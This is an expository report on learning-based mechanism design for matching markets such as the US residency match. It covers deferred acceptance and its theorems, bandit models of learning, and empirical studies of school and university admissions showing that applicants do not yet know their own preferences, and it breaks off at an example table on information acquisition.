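# Learning-based mechanism design: matching people when they do not yet know their own preferences

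## How the residency match works and what it assumes about preferences

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making collective decisions when the relevant facts, usually people's preferences, are known only to the individuals involved. In matching, one of its most applied parts, a clearinghouse collects rankings from two groups, such as new doctors and hospitals, and an algorithm turns those rankings into assignments. Most of the theory assumes that each participant can rank their options correctly. Learning-based mechanism design drops that assumption. It studies markets in which people learn their preferences by inquiring, trying partners out or drawing on other people's records, and examines how much of the older theory still holds when the rankings are only estimates.

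The best-known application of the older theory is the match that places new doctors in residencies, the years of supervised hospital training that follow medical school in the United States. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a private non-profit, runs the match every year.

### From application to assignment

Students apply to residency programmes in their final year of medical school. Programmes interview some of them, and afterwards each side ranks its possible partners in a rank-order list. Programmes also state how many places they have. Neither side has to rank everyone, and leaving a name off the list amounts to refusing that match. In practice the lists are short, because applicants and programmes generally rank only those they have interviewed with (Roth and Peranson, *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, 1999). The NRMP then runs its algorithm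 on the lists, and the result binds both sides.

The 2026 round was the largest so far, according to NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). Of 53,373 registered applicants, 48,050 certified a rank-order list. They competed for 44,344 positions in 6,809 programmes, and the algorithm filled 41,482, or 93.5%. Applicants without a position could then apply for unfilled ones through a supplemental programme in the same week, which began with 2,851 positions and ended with 219 still unfilled.

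According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 79.8% of applicants who submitted a ranked list obtained a first-year position. The rate was 93.5% for final-year students at US schools that grant the MD degree, but 56.4% for foreign citizens trained at medical schools abroad.

Before the clearinghouse, hospitals competed by making offers earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, Roth and Peranson write, students were typically signing contracts two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this in 1945 by agreeing not to release transcripts or letters of recommendation before a set date, which moved hiring back to the final year. Hospitals then competed by shortening deadlines. Students had ten days to answer an offer in 1945 but less than twelve hours by 1950, and some had to decide before they hung up the telephone. The first centralised match, in 1952, was a response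 to these "exploding" offers. A student who signed two years ahead had seen little of medicine and even less of the hospital, and one who had to answer on the telephone could not wait to compare offers. A late, simultaneous match gives both sides more time to form a view, although the matching theory that developed around it does not depend on this benefit.

### Stability and deferred acceptance

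A blocking pair is an applicant and a programme that both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A programme with several places need only prefer the applicant to one of the people it was assigned, or to an empty place. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and assigns nobody a partner they find unacceptable. The members of a blocking pair have a motive to ignore the clearinghouse and deal with each other, and if enough pairs do so, the clearinghouse fails. Roth and Peranson report strong empirical evidence that the clearinghouses that last are generally those that produce stable matchings.

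Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, set out the procedure that finds one, now known as deferred acceptance. When applicants do the proposing, it goes like this:

1. Each applicant proposes to the programme at the top of their list.
2. Each programme compares the proposals it has received, holds the best ones up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
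3. Each rejected applicant proposes to the next programme on their list. Programmes compare the newcomers with those they are already holding, and may drop someone they held before.
4. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to propose, every held proposal becomes a final match.

The procedure is named for step 2, in which a programme holds an offer without accepting it until the end. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes the same steps to applicants, calling a held offer a "tentative" match from which a rival the programme prefers can "bump" them.

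The table shows what the procedure does in a small market with three applicants, p1, p2 and p3, and three programmes, a1, a2 and a3, with one place each. (The letters stand for players and arms, the terms used in the learning models for the side that must learn its preferences and the possible partners on the other side.) The second column gives each participant's list, best first, and the other two give the partner each participant ends up with, along with that partner's position on the list.

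| Participant | Rank-order list | Applicants propose | Programmes propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a1, a2, a3 | a1 (1st) | a2 (2nd) |
| p2 | a2, a1, a3 | a2 (1st) | a1 (2nd) |
| p3 | a3, a1, a2 | a3 (1st) | a3 (1st) |
| a1 | p2, p3, p1 | p1 (3rd) | p2 (1st) |
| a2 | p1, p2, p3 | p2 (2nd) | p1 (1st) |
| a3 | p3, p1, p2 | p3 (1st) | p3 (1st) |

If the applicants propose, each proposes to a different programme, so all three get their first choice in one round. If the programmes propose, a1 goes to p2, a2 to p1 and a3 to p3, and every programme gets its first choice, also in one round. Both matchings are stable. No applicant would gain by leaving the first and no programme would gain by leaving the second, so neither contains a pair who would both gain by leaving. No other matching is stable, because a3 and p3 rank each other first and would block any matching that separated them.

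### The change of proposer in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s the NRMP used an algorithm that relied mainly on proposals from programmes. Student groups argued that it favoured employers and that applicants might do better by submitting a ranking other than their real one. The NRMP's board commissioned a new design in the autumn of 1995 and voted in May 1997 to adopt the applicant-proposing algorithm that Roth and Peranson had built. The first match using it took place in March 1998.

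Their algorithm adapts textbook deferred acceptance to handle couples, who submit joint lists of pairs of jobs, and positions that require a separate first-year post elsewhere. These links can make a hospital regret a rejection. For example, it might reject one doctor to hold another, who then withdraws because their spouse has lost a place in the same city. With couples in the market, a stable matching may not exist. Roth and Peranson therefore brought applicants in one at a time, single applicants before couples, and repaired each instability as it appeared. In their tests on old data, this procedure always found a stable matching.

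Roth and Peranson also reran past matches under both algorithms. In the five years they examined (1987 and 1993 to 1996), between 14 and 21 of more than 20,000 applicants a year, or about 0.1%, would have received a different match, and most of them preferred the result of applicant proposals. In the three-by-three market, by contrast, two of the three applicants do better when applicants propose. Roth and Peranson attributed the difference to the limited number of interviews. The set of stable matchings shrinks as the market grows if each applicant can interview at only a few places, even when tastes are unrelated, but not if applicants can interview anywhere. The burden of acquiring information was therefore already shaping the outcome of the match, although the formal theory did not model it.

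### What the theorems guarantee

Four results carry most of the weight, and all of them concern the simple market without couples.

The first is that a stable matching always exists, whatever preferences the lists contain. Gale and Shapley proved this by showing that deferred acceptance produces one. Suppose an applicant prefers some programme to their final match. They must have proposed to that programme earlier and been rejected because it had someone it preferred. A programme only replaces an applicant it holds with one it prefers, so at the end it still has someone it prefers to the rejected applicant, and the two do not form a blocking pair.

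Deferred acceptance also gives every member of the proposing side the best partner they could have in any stable matching. When applicants propose, they all get their best stable outcome at once, even though they compete with one another. *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) reproduces Gale and Shapley's proof. Call a programme possible for an applicant if some stable matching pairs them. The proof shows that no applicant is ever rejected by a programme that is possible for them. Suppose this does happen, and that the first time it does, programme a rejects applicant p in favour of applicant q. No programme possible for q has rejected q yet, and q has worked down their list as far as a, so q prefers a to any other programme possible for q. Any matching that paired p with a, and gave q some other possible programme, would then have q and a as a blocking pair. So a was not possible for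 p after all, which contradicts the assumption. The matching that is best for one side is also the worst stable matching for the other.

The third result is that applicant-proposing deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants, meaning that no applicant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. Roth proved this in 1982, and Dubins and Freedman proved it independently in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (1981). Roth's proof first shows that if any false list gets an applicant a better programme, then so does the list that moves that programme to the top. It then shows that a lie of this kind, if it does not hurt the liar, hurts no other applicant either. When everyone reports truthfully, the applicant who proposes in the last round goes to a programme that nobody else had proposed to. Since no applicant is worse off under the lie, nobody else has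 a reason to propose to that programme now, so that pair stays matched. Repeating the argument backwards through the rounds shows that the liar's match does not change either.

Roth showed that no stable mechanism can be strategy-proof for both sides, and the three-by-three market shows why. A stable mechanism must pick one of the two columns in the table, and either choice lets someone gain by submitting a false list. Suppose it picks the applicants' favourite, which leaves a2 with p2. If a2 then claims that only p1 is acceptable, the only stable matching is the programmes' favourite, and a2 gets p1, its real first choice. If the mechanism instead picks the programmes' favourite, p1 can gain in the same way by listing only a1. A mechanism can be strategy-proof for both sides if it gives up stability. Roth's example is a rule in which one side picks in a fixed order and the other side has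 no say.

In *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, Roth (1985) proved that, unlike in the simple model, no stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for programmes with several places, even if the programmes propose. For applicants in the actual match, which includes couples and linked positions, the honesty guarantee holds only approximately, though Roth and Peranson's experiments suggest the approximation is close.

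### Where the guarantees depend on known preferences

Official guidance is based on the third result. NRMP's *Intro to The Match* describes the lists as statements of "true preferences", and LSU GME's *The Match Process*, a guide for applicants, advises ranking programmes by true preference rather than by the expected chance of getting in. This is sound advice on whether to be strategic, but it assumes that the applicant already has a true ranking.

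The theory makes the same assumption. In Roth's model, each agent has a complete and strict ranking, and his discussion of incentives starts from the premise that "each agent alone knows his own preferences". Economists have mostly studied the problem that preferences are private, so the mechanism must give people a reason to reveal them. Learning-based mechanism design addresses a different problem, which is that people may not yet know their own preferences.

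Suppose that, in the small market described earlier, p1 would be happier at a2 than at a1 but could find this out only by working at both. p1 goes by reputation and submits the same list as before (a1, a2, a3). When applicants propose, everyone gets their stated first choice, so p1 goes to a1. This matching is stable under the submitted lists, but p1 and a2 are a blocking pair under p1's true preferences, since a2 ranks p1 first.

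If p1 had known their own preferences, both p1 and p2 would have proposed to a2 in the first round. Programme a2 would have kept p1 and rejected p2, who would then have proposed to a1, which ranks p2 first. Because of p1's mistake, p1, a1 and a2 all miss their best partners, while p2 benefits. One person's ignorance changes other people's assignments, which does not happen when someone chooses a restaurant badly.

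Inaccurate lists affect the four results to different degrees. Deferred acceptance still finds a matching that is stable according to the submitted lists, but an applicant and a program may in fact prefer each other to their assigned matches. Similarly, the algorithm gives each applicant the best stable partner only according to those lists. In the example, the matching it picks as best for applicants is unstable once p1's real preferences replace the submitted ones.

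Honest ranking needs an extra assumption when applicants can only estimate their preferences. If everyone else's lists are fixed, applicant-proposing deferred acceptance in effect gives an applicant the programme they rank highest among those within their reach, and their own list does not affect which programmes those are. An applicant with only estimates therefore does best to rank programmes by expected value, provided that a programme being within reach is not evidence of how good it is for them. This assumption can fail if a programme is good at judging who will flourish there, because its willingness to take an applicant is then evidence about the match, and the applicant has to submit a list before seeing it. The theorem also does not help applicants decide how much to find out before ranking programmes.

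The impossibility result still holds when people are unsure of their preferences. A mechanism designed for them must also work when they happen to be sure, and Roth's argument applies unchanged to that case.

The designers of the modern match knew that rankings are uncertain, but they did not include this uncertainty in their model. Roth and Peranson relay an argument from the debate over the redesign that a change of algorithm matters more to the few applicants affected than to the programmes. The reasoning was that a programme may see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates, while applicants may be unable to tell whether their first or second choice offers the better education but can certainly tell whether they would rather live in Seattle or Miami.

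### Learning by trying: the bandit problem

If preferences have to be discovered, somebody must decide how to discover them and how much loss to accept in the process. Statisticians study the simplest version of this problem as the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which yields a random reward with an unknown average, and wants a high total over time. The player can use each pull either for exploitation, which means pulling the arm that has done best so far, or for exploration, which means pulling another arm to learn about it.

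For example, a doctor might fill in each day at one of two clinics. A day goes well with probability 0.6 at clinic A and 0.5 at clinic B, but the doctor does not know these probabilities. The difference of 0.1 is the reward gap, written Δ. Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the better option. If the doctor spends 80 of the first 100 days at A and 20 at B, the expected regret is 20 × 0.1 = 2 good days.

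One way to proceed is explore-then-commit, which samples every arm a fixed number of times and then keeps the one with the better average. If the doctor spends ten days at each clinic, exploring loses one good day on average. But ten days is a small sample for a gap of 0.1. About one time in three, the doctor would settle on the wrong clinic (deciding ties by a coin toss) and lose an average of a tenth of a good day on every day that followed. A longer trial makes this error rarer but loses more good days during exploration. The number of samples needed to tell two arms apart grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the trial.

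The upper confidence bound (UCB) method avoids a fixed trial period. It scores each arm by adding a margin for uncertainty to its average so far, then picks the arm with the highest score. A common margin is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of days so far and n is the number spent at that arm. Suppose after 100 days A has an average of 0.60 from 80 days and B has 0.50 from 20. The margins are about 0.34 and 0.68, so A scores 0.94 and B scores 1.18. The doctor should go to B despite its lower average, because so little is known about it. If B's average stays at 0.50, its margin narrows with each visit, and A regains the lead once B has had about 50 days in total. Over a long period, the number of visits to the worse arm grows only with the logarithm of time.

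The statistician Michael Jordan, together with Lydia Liu and Horia Mania, extended this problem to matching. In the model Jordan presents in *The Decision-Making Side of Data Science*, several players choose among the same arms, and the arms have preferences over players. When two players pull the same arm, only the one it prefers receives a reward. A player may therefore never be able to get their best arm, which makes it a poor benchmark for regret. Jordan instead compares each player's reward with the reward from their partner in a stable matching. Later literature calls the difference stable regret.

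Regret also depends on which stable matching is used as the benchmark. Suppose that in the small market p1 earns 0.9 per round with a1 and 0.6 with a2. The player-optimal stable matching, which is the best one for every player, pairs p1 with a1, and the player-pessimal one, which is the worst for every player, pairs p1 with a2. After 100 rounds with a2, p1 has a regret of 30 against the player-optimal matching and zero against the player-pessimal one. A bound on regret therefore means little unless the benchmark is specified.

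The bandit model fits markets where people match repeatedly much better than markets where they match once. A driver on a ride-hailing platform has thousands of matches to learn from, but a doctor normally goes through the residency match once and cannot try several hospitals before choosing one. In one-time matches, people have to learn about their options from other sources, such as interviews or the experience of earlier applicants.

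### Where the name comes from

The field has no settled name. Jordan's talk *On Learning-Aware Mechanism Design* ranged well beyond matching without payments, covering people who adapt their behaviour to a classifier, matching markets with transfers (payments made as part of the match) and contracts used for statistical inference. The wording closest to this report's title is in *Learn to Match with No Regret*, a 2022 paper on ride-hailing and similar markets by Min, Wang and colleagues, including Jordan. They use "learning-based mechanism design" to mean using data streams from digital markets to build mechanisms that adapt, and a few lines later they use "learning-aware market design" for much the same thing.

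Sven Seuken led a related project in economics and computation in Zurich, funded by the European Research Council. The project proposed mechanisms that "use machine learning internally" and still work well when people have incomplete knowledge of their own preferences, according to its summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Its two applications were school choice and spectrum auctions, where there are far too many possible bundles for any bidder to value them all. Participants in Jordan's bandit markets learn over many rounds from the rewards they receive, whereas in Seuken's project the learning takes place inside the mechanism, which has to work with the incomplete preferences that people can report.

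## Evidence that participants do not fully know their own preferences

A person's rank-order list may differ from the ranking that would suit them for three reasons. They may misreport on purpose, for example by ranking a safe school first to improve their chance of getting in. They may misjudge their chances and leave out a school they would love because they assume it would reject them. Or they may rank honestly, with a fair idea of their chances, and still not know where they would be happiest. Strategy-proof mechanisms remove the motive for misreporting, although experiments find that some people do it anyway. Published admission figures can correct wrong beliefs about chances, but neither remedy helps people who do not yet know what they want.

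Economists cannot tell from a single list which of these three produced it, because any of them could have. They therefore look for people who choose twice, or for events that should make no difference to anyone whose preferences are already settled.

### Early and late offers in German university admissions

Grenet, He and Kübler (2022) found such an event in Germany in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*. The German clearinghouse runs the first stages of deferred acceptance in real time, with universities making the proposals. Students receive offers over several weeks and can hold more than one at once. The offers do not expire during this phase, and universities cannot withdraw them. An algorithm then completes the match for students who have not yet accepted an offer.

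Some offers arrive earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to the student's preferences. A student who already had a complete ranking would wait to see which programmes were available and choose the one they ranked highest, regardless of when each offer arrived.

The students in the study instead accepted early offers more often than later ones. They were not rushing to beat a deadline, since their offers did not expire quickly like those that caused problems in the market for new doctors in the 1940s. Grenet and colleagues also found that early offers were no more desirable than later ones, so better programmes do not explain the pattern either.

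Their explanation is that students need effort to find out what they want, and they direct it at programmes they know they can get into. They support this with survey evidence from students and a theoretical model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a student is sure of a place at the local university and values it at 6. Two distant programmes, A and B, are each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to the student, who has time to investigate only one. Without investigation, each is worth 5 on average, so the student would not leave home for either.

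A now makes an early offer, while B has an even chance of making one later. If the student investigates A, they go there if it turns out well and stay at home otherwise, which is worth 8 on average. Investigating B helps only if B is good and also makes an offer, which happens a quarter of the time, so it is worth 7 on average. The student therefore investigates A and accepts it half the time, but never accepts B, even if its offer arrives. If both offers had arrived at the start, investigating either would have been equally good, and a student who chose by coin toss would have had a 25% chance of accepting each programme. The early offer raises A's chance of being accepted from 25% to 50%, even though A itself is the same.

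In the example, the timing of offers also affects how well the student does. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the student must choose what to investigate before knowing whether either programme will accept them. If each programme independently has an even chance of accepting them, the plan is worth 7 on average. A student who first learns which programmes will accept them can avoid investigating one that won't, which raises the average to 7.5.

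Grenet and colleagues propose a mechanism based on this advantage, which releases all the early offers on a single day. Students then know what is available before they do their research, and are no longer influenced by which offer happened to arrive first. They find that this makes the matching more efficient. Some students may not gain, because the number of places is fixed and a student who discovers that they like a programme may take someone else's place. The gains also depend on the assumption that students are still learning what they want, so they are not further evidence for it.

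They also need to be weighed against the burden of a longer procedure. France already lets students delay their decision in the hope of a better offer. *Sequential College Admission Mechanisms and Off-Platform Options*, a 2025 study of that system, estimates that the burden of waiting is large, but finds that students still end up with better assignments than in a single round. The French gains come largely from a different source, the seats freed up by students who leave for places outside the platform. A single release day might spare German students some of the waiting, but that would depend on how long they then had to decide.

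Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, independently reproduced the German study's main claims in the statistical package Stata, and then again in the programming language R after rebuilding the analysis data from scratch. The early-offer effect is therefore unlikely to come from a coding error, but rerunning the same data cannot show whether learning causes it.

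### Changed choices in New York

In New York's high school match, researchers can observe the same families choosing twice. *Match or Mismatch* (Narita, 2015) studies the match for the 2004–5 school year, in which 91,289 applicants could each rank up to 12 of more than 700 programmes. The city ran deferred acceptance on these lists, and families unhappy with the result could then reapply by naming up to three schools they now preferred. They risked nothing, because a family whose reapplication failed kept its original school. The two applications were about five months apart on average.

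About 7% of families reapplied. Of these, 71% asked for a school that they had originally ranked below their assigned school or had not ranked at all. This group makes up about 5% of all applicants, and Narita argues that most of them must have changed their minds. The argument relies on the strategy-proofness of deferred acceptance. Suppose a family was assigned school s and now asks for school t, which it had ranked lower or left out even though its first list had room to spare. If its preferences had not changed, it made an error either the first time, by not ranking t above s when it preferred t, or the second time, by asking for t when it preferred s. The argument covers the roughly 80% of reversals that came from families with room left on their lists.

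Most reapplicants also said they had learned something, either about the schools or about what mattered to them. Many had not realised how far away the assigned school was, or how painful the journey would be. These are different kinds of ignorance, since a person can know that a journey takes an hour without knowing what it is like to make it every morning. Narita's model allows either interpretation, because both kinds distort the first list in the same way and have the same consequences for welfare. Much of what this literature calls not knowing one's preferences is a mixture of the two.

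The second lists also look better informed. The schools on them were more than 20% closer to home and academically no worse, and observable features of schools explained more of the variation in first choices than they had in the first round.

However, only families who reapply reveal a change of mind, and many others may have changed their minds without reapplying. The form took time to fill in and required a written reason, and only 21% of reapplications succeeded. To estimate how much change these obstacles conceal, Narita uses the fact that lotteries partly determine who gets their first choice. Suppose there were no obstacles to reapplying and assignments were completely random. A family assigned its old second choice, or any lower one, would then stay put only if that school had since become its favourite. Only one school can be a family's favourite, so the probabilities of staying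 put at each of the lower ranks could add up to at most one. In fact they add up to 9.5, an average of about 86% at each of the eleven ranks below the first. Only substantial obstacles to reapplying, or a new fondness for the assigned school, can explain why so many families stayed put.

The same comparison shows that preferences changed. Among families who had received their first choice, 2.5% reapplied. Given how strongly the burden of reapplying discouraged other families, a larger number must have stopped preferring their first choice but not reapplied. Narita's full model, which allows for the lotteries being only partly random, implies substantially more change in underlying demand than in observed choices. The 5% of families who reversed their rankings are therefore a lower bound on the share whose preferences changed.

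To measure the harm, Narita reran the first match using families' estimated preferences after learning. Most families would have received a different school. The average loss from matching on the earlier preferences was equivalent to travelling more than an extra mile every school day. New York's reapplication process, in which officials decided case by case, recovered some of this loss, and in simulations a centralised second round recovered more than twice as much. Unlike the raw counts, these estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that families rank truthfully in the first round and have finished learning by the second.

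### School switching in Amsterdam

The children in New York had still not attended the schools on their second lists. In *School choice, school switching, and optimal assignment*, Oosterbeek, Rozsos and van der Klaauw (2025) study what pupils do after they start at their assigned schools. Amsterdam has assigned children to secondary schools by deferred acceptance since 2015, at about the age of 12. The system does well on the city's main measure, which is how many pupils get one of their top choices. Of the 42,782 pupils in the study, 84% got their first choice. But 18% of all the pupils later changed schools, and those who had got their first choice were only slightly less likely to do so than the rest.

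About 20% of pupils who missed their first choice later switched schools, but only 3% went to a school they had ranked above the one they started at. The other switchers moved to schools they had ranked lower, had not ranked, or could not have ranked because the schools were outside the match. This is weaker evidence of changed minds than it seems, because popular schools in Amsterdam often refuse transfers, so pupils who still wanted their first choice may have been unable to transfer there.

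Oosterbeek and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the switches could have been predicted. They first estimated what pupils generally want, using distance from home, school characteristics and how other pupils of the same sex, immigration background and academic track ranked the schools. They then calculated the probability that each pupil would put each school first. They call a first choice hard to rationalise if it had a low probability, because only an unusually strong personal taste for the school could explain it. Finally, they checked whether pupils who made such choices and were admitted to those schools were more likely to leave.

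Each additional percentage point of predicted probability was associated with about 2% lower odds of switching, after controlling for the school and the pupil's characteristics. Using only information available at the time of application, the full model correctly identified 63% of the pupils who later switched.

That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is. The model also wrongly flagged 34% of the pupils who stayed, and five times as many pupils stayed as switched. Out of every 100 pupils it flagged as likely to switch, only about 27 did, compared with 17 out of 100 among all pupils who got their first choice. This may be good enough to justify a warning on the application website, one use that Oosterbeek and colleagues suggest, but it would be a poor basis for overruling anyone. They also simulate a stronger policy that deletes schools from a pupil's list when the predicted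 risk of switching is high, and find that it lowers the predicted switching rate by about 15%. They treat this as an upper limit on what better information could achieve.

An unusual choice also may not be a mistake. A child may pick a distant school for its orchestra, which the model does not account for, and be right to do so. The link with switching shows that unusual choices go wrong more often than others, but most of the pupils who made them did not switch.

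### Whether something other than learning could explain the results

All three studies infer ignorance from behaviour that could have other causes, such as a change in circumstances. A family that moves house may want a different school even if it was right about the first. In New York, fewer than 5% of reapplicants gave moving as their reason. In Amsterdam, about 7% of switches coincided with a move and almost a third with signs of poor academic performance, such as repeating a year. Leaving out both groups barely changes the relationship between unusual choices and switching.

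In the Amsterdam results, however, the relationship between making an unusual first choice and switching schools is strongest for pupils who moved house. If a move were simply an outside event that forced a change of school, these pupils should have been no more likely than others to have made an unusual first choice. Oosterbeek and colleagues suggest that parents consider how well the school is working out when they decide whether to move. This is plausible, but the estimate rests on only 429 switches and is imprecise. The German study is much less exposed to this problem. A student's circumstances may well change over the summer, but there is no reason for them to change in favour of whichever university happened to write first.

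Attachment is harder to rule out in Germany. People often value a thing more once they have it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. A student who has held an offer for three weeks may have pictured life in that city and told their parents, and may by then prefer it without having learned anything. Relief at having a place, or a head start in looking for a room, would also make early offers more attractive, which is the pattern Grenet and colleagues found. The acceptance rates alone therefore cannot separate attachment from learning, and the case for learning relies on the survey. The distinction matters for the proposed mechanism because its efficiency gains come from better-informed choices, which attachment would not produce. Releasing offers on one day removes the advantage of arriving first under either explanation.

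Narita's estimates suggest that families in New York grew fonder of the school they had been assigned, and that this made them less likely to reapply. The families who reversed their rankings did so despite this attachment.

The weak point of the New York evidence is that families may have made mistakes in their first lists. Narita shows that no family with constant preferences could have gained by submitting the lists that these families submitted, but some families with constant preferences might have submitted them anyway, because people do not always do what is best for them. For example, a family might have left out a school it loved because it thought the application was hopeless, then listed the school when reapplying because a neighbour's child had got in. Its preferences would appear to have changed in the data, although only its view of its chances had. Fewer than 5% of families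 said they had reapplied because of a mistake, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a family that misunderstood the system might not know that it had made one. Reapplicants also had some incentive to shade their answers, since officials would read them, but Narita points out that a mistake or a house move would have sounded more legitimate than new information.

No single rival explanation accounts for all of these findings. Changed circumstances cannot explain the German timing effect, and attachment cannot explain why New York families turned against schools they had been assigned. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that many participants submit lists before they know what they want, but their number is much less certain. The visible reversals in New York imply at least a few per cent of families, or somewhat less if some reversals were errors, and any higher estimate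 depends on a model.

### What is known about residency applicants

Nobody has comparable evidence for the residency match, and its design makes such evidence hard to collect because applicants who match have no second round in which to reveal a change of mind. Most of New York's families stayed put when changing their minds required only a form. By contrast, a resident who regrets the choice can try to transfer, but this is so difficult that a low transfer rate would not show that residents had chosen well.

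The remaining evidence comes from surveys in which applicants report how well they felt able to judge the programmes they ranked. Interest in this question grew after 2020, when the pandemic moved residency interviews onto video. A common complaint since then has been that applicants learn more over video about the formal side of a programme, such as its curriculum and schedule, than about how the residents get on or what living in the city would be like. This fits the idea that applicants rank programmes without important information, in this case the information that is hardest to look up.

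The evidence from these surveys is weak. Many cover a single specialty or a single hospital's applicants, and those who reply may not be typical. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because the pandemic changed much else about applying, including how many interviews a student could afford once they no longer had to pay for flights. A more basic problem is that the surveys measure applicants' confidence rather than their accuracy. An applicant may feel well informed after a pleasant day at a hospital and be wrong, or feel unsure after a video call and still rank the programmes correctly. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to record what applicants expected of each programme and ask the same people again after a year of working there. Even then, the answers would cover only the programme each person joined.

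## Learning before the match through interviews and other costly inquiry

Interviews, visits and other inquiries before a match take time and money, and some markets involve many of them. Ashlagi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Matching with Interviews*, note that sports medicine fellowships interview more than 23 applicants per place on average. To reduce this burden, a designer must decide which pairs should meet and in what order, since the result of one interview can make another unnecessary. The designer also needs a definition of stability that applies when most pairs have never met.

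### Interim stability

Ashlagi and colleagues use a notion called interim stability. Each participant values the partners they have interviewed at the value the interview revealed, and everyone else at the value they expected beforehand. A matching is interim-stable if every matched pair has interviewed and no blocking pair exists under those valuations.

In the earlier example, the student has a local place worth 6 and counts a distant programme as 5 without having investigated it, so the student keeps the local place even if the distant programme's true value is 10. Interim stability therefore leaves some good matches undiscovered, but it needs far fewer interviews than a guarantee about true preferences, which could require almost every pair to meet.

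### Deferred acceptance with interviews built in

Ashlagi and colleagues study a market with n applicants and n positions. Everyone agrees in advance on a public ranking of each side, based on things like salary and prestige. An interview then adds a personal surprise for both parties, which is as likely to be good as bad. Their algorithm extends deferred acceptance as follows:

1. Each unmatched applicant points to the position they currently value most among those that have not rejected them.
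2. The algorithm takes the publicly highest-ranked position that anyone is pointing to, and picks that position's favourite among the applicants pointing to it.
3. If the two have not met, they normally interview and update their valuations. The position rejects the applicant unseen only if it already holds someone it prefers and the applicant's public rank is lower than its own.
4. If they have already met, the position keeps whichever it prefers of this applicant and the one it holds, and rejects the other.
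5. The process repeats until everyone has a match.

At least one interview in four leaves both sides at least as keen as before. After such an interview, the pair matches provisionally, and the position stops interviewing applicants who rank below both its own level and its provisional match. A long run of interviews that leave either side less keen is very unlikely, so applicants mostly interview with positions near their own place in the public ranking. With high probability, nobody has more than a constant times log² n interviews.

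The constant in the proof is large, however. It allows up to 2,000 log² n interviews, which for a market of 40,000 is about 470,000 each, more than ten times the number of positions. The theorem shows that the number of interviews grows slowly with market size, but gives little indication of how many a residency applicant would need. The agreed ranking is also a strong assumption, since an applicant who already knows that they prefer Seattle to Miami violates it.

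The algorithm uses the result of each interview to choose the next, but many real markets hold all their interviews before matching. For these markets, Ashlagi and colleagues offer a second method that fixes the interviews in advance and needs at most about log³ n interviews per participant. It assumes that participants fall into tiers and that no interview can make someone prefer a lower tier to a higher one.

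If everyone is in a single tier, random interviews work well. They fail when all positions look alike but every position ranks the applicants in the same order. Applicants then take positions in order of rank, until one position remains for the weakest. With 1,000 positions and 50 random interviews each, the chance that the weakest applicant has interviewed at that position is 5%. Lining up the positions and giving applicants of similar rank overlapping blocks of them solves this problem. Stronger applicants then take positions within the block, and a weaker applicant can expect to have interviewed at one of those left over.

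### Two interviews per applicant

*Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching* (Babaioff, Gil and Romm, 2026) lowers the average number of interviews to about two by making stronger assumptions. In its main case, participants cannot tell possible partners apart before meeting them, and each interview is equally likely to raise or lower a participant's valuation. The algorithm takes one unmatched applicant at a time and sends them to the position they value most. If several positions are tied, it chooses an unfilled one if there is one, and otherwise the one that values its current match least. The two interview only if the position would, on current expectations, prefer the new applicant.

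An applicant who likes a position more than expected after an interview has no reason to want one they have not seen, so they stop interviewing. This happens half the time at each interview, so applicants average two interviews. The position may like the applicant less than expected, but that does no harm as long as no applicant it would prefer wants to move. The difficult part of the proof concerns applicants whom a position later drops for someone better, since they must start interviewing again and may displace others. Babaioff and colleagues show that these chains of displacement add only on the order of log³ n interviews across the whole market.

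A market of two applicants and two positions shows why fewer interviews are not always enough. With only two interviews, each applicant meets one position and must match with it. Suppose the first applicant is disappointed with the first position, and the second position is disappointed with the second applicant. The first applicant and the second position then each expect to prefer the other to their current match, so they form a blocking pair. At least one such pair arises with probability 7/16, or about 44%. In general, no algorithm that always stops at 2c − 2 interviews, where c is the size of the smaller side, can guarantee interim stability. This does not rule out an algorithm that averages fewer than two by conducting extra interviews only when needed.

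Some people will also be much unluckier than average. Among 1,000 applicants, about one will be disappointed ten times in a row. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore find that the busiest participant's burden must grow at least as fast as log n, even when everyone looks alike in advance. This is compatible with the earlier result, which describes the average participant.

If applicants start with preferences but all applicants initially look alike to the positions, the guarantee weakens to four interviews per position. It is still unknown whether any constant number is enough in general.

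Interviewing one pair at a time would also take far too long in a large market, so Babaioff and colleagues propose a version in which most applicants interview simultaneously in rounds. With 40,000 applicants and at least 153 more positions than applicants, this version would take at most about 19 rounds on average. Residency interviews have no coordinator to run such rounds, and applicants and programmes arrange them independently over a single season.

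### Inspecting as if choosing last

A match can be interim stable even if someone would like to keep looking. The student with the local place would want to investigate the distant programme if it were open to them and investigating cost less than the average gain of 2.

Immorlica, Leshno and colleagues (2020), in *Information Acquisition in Matching Markets*, include this motive in a model of college admissions. Colleges rank students by known priorities, such as exam scores, so only the students have anything to learn. An outcome is stable if, given what students know, none could move to a college they prefer and none would want to inspect another college. It is regret-free stable if each student has also inspected exactly the colleges they would have inspected had they waited for everyone else to finish. A student who chooses last knows which colleges would admit them, so does not waste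 effort inspecting the others.

The table gives one of their examples. Each college is worth the amount shown if it suits the student, and nothing otherwise.

| College | Value if suitable | Chance of being suitable | Cost of inspection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 |

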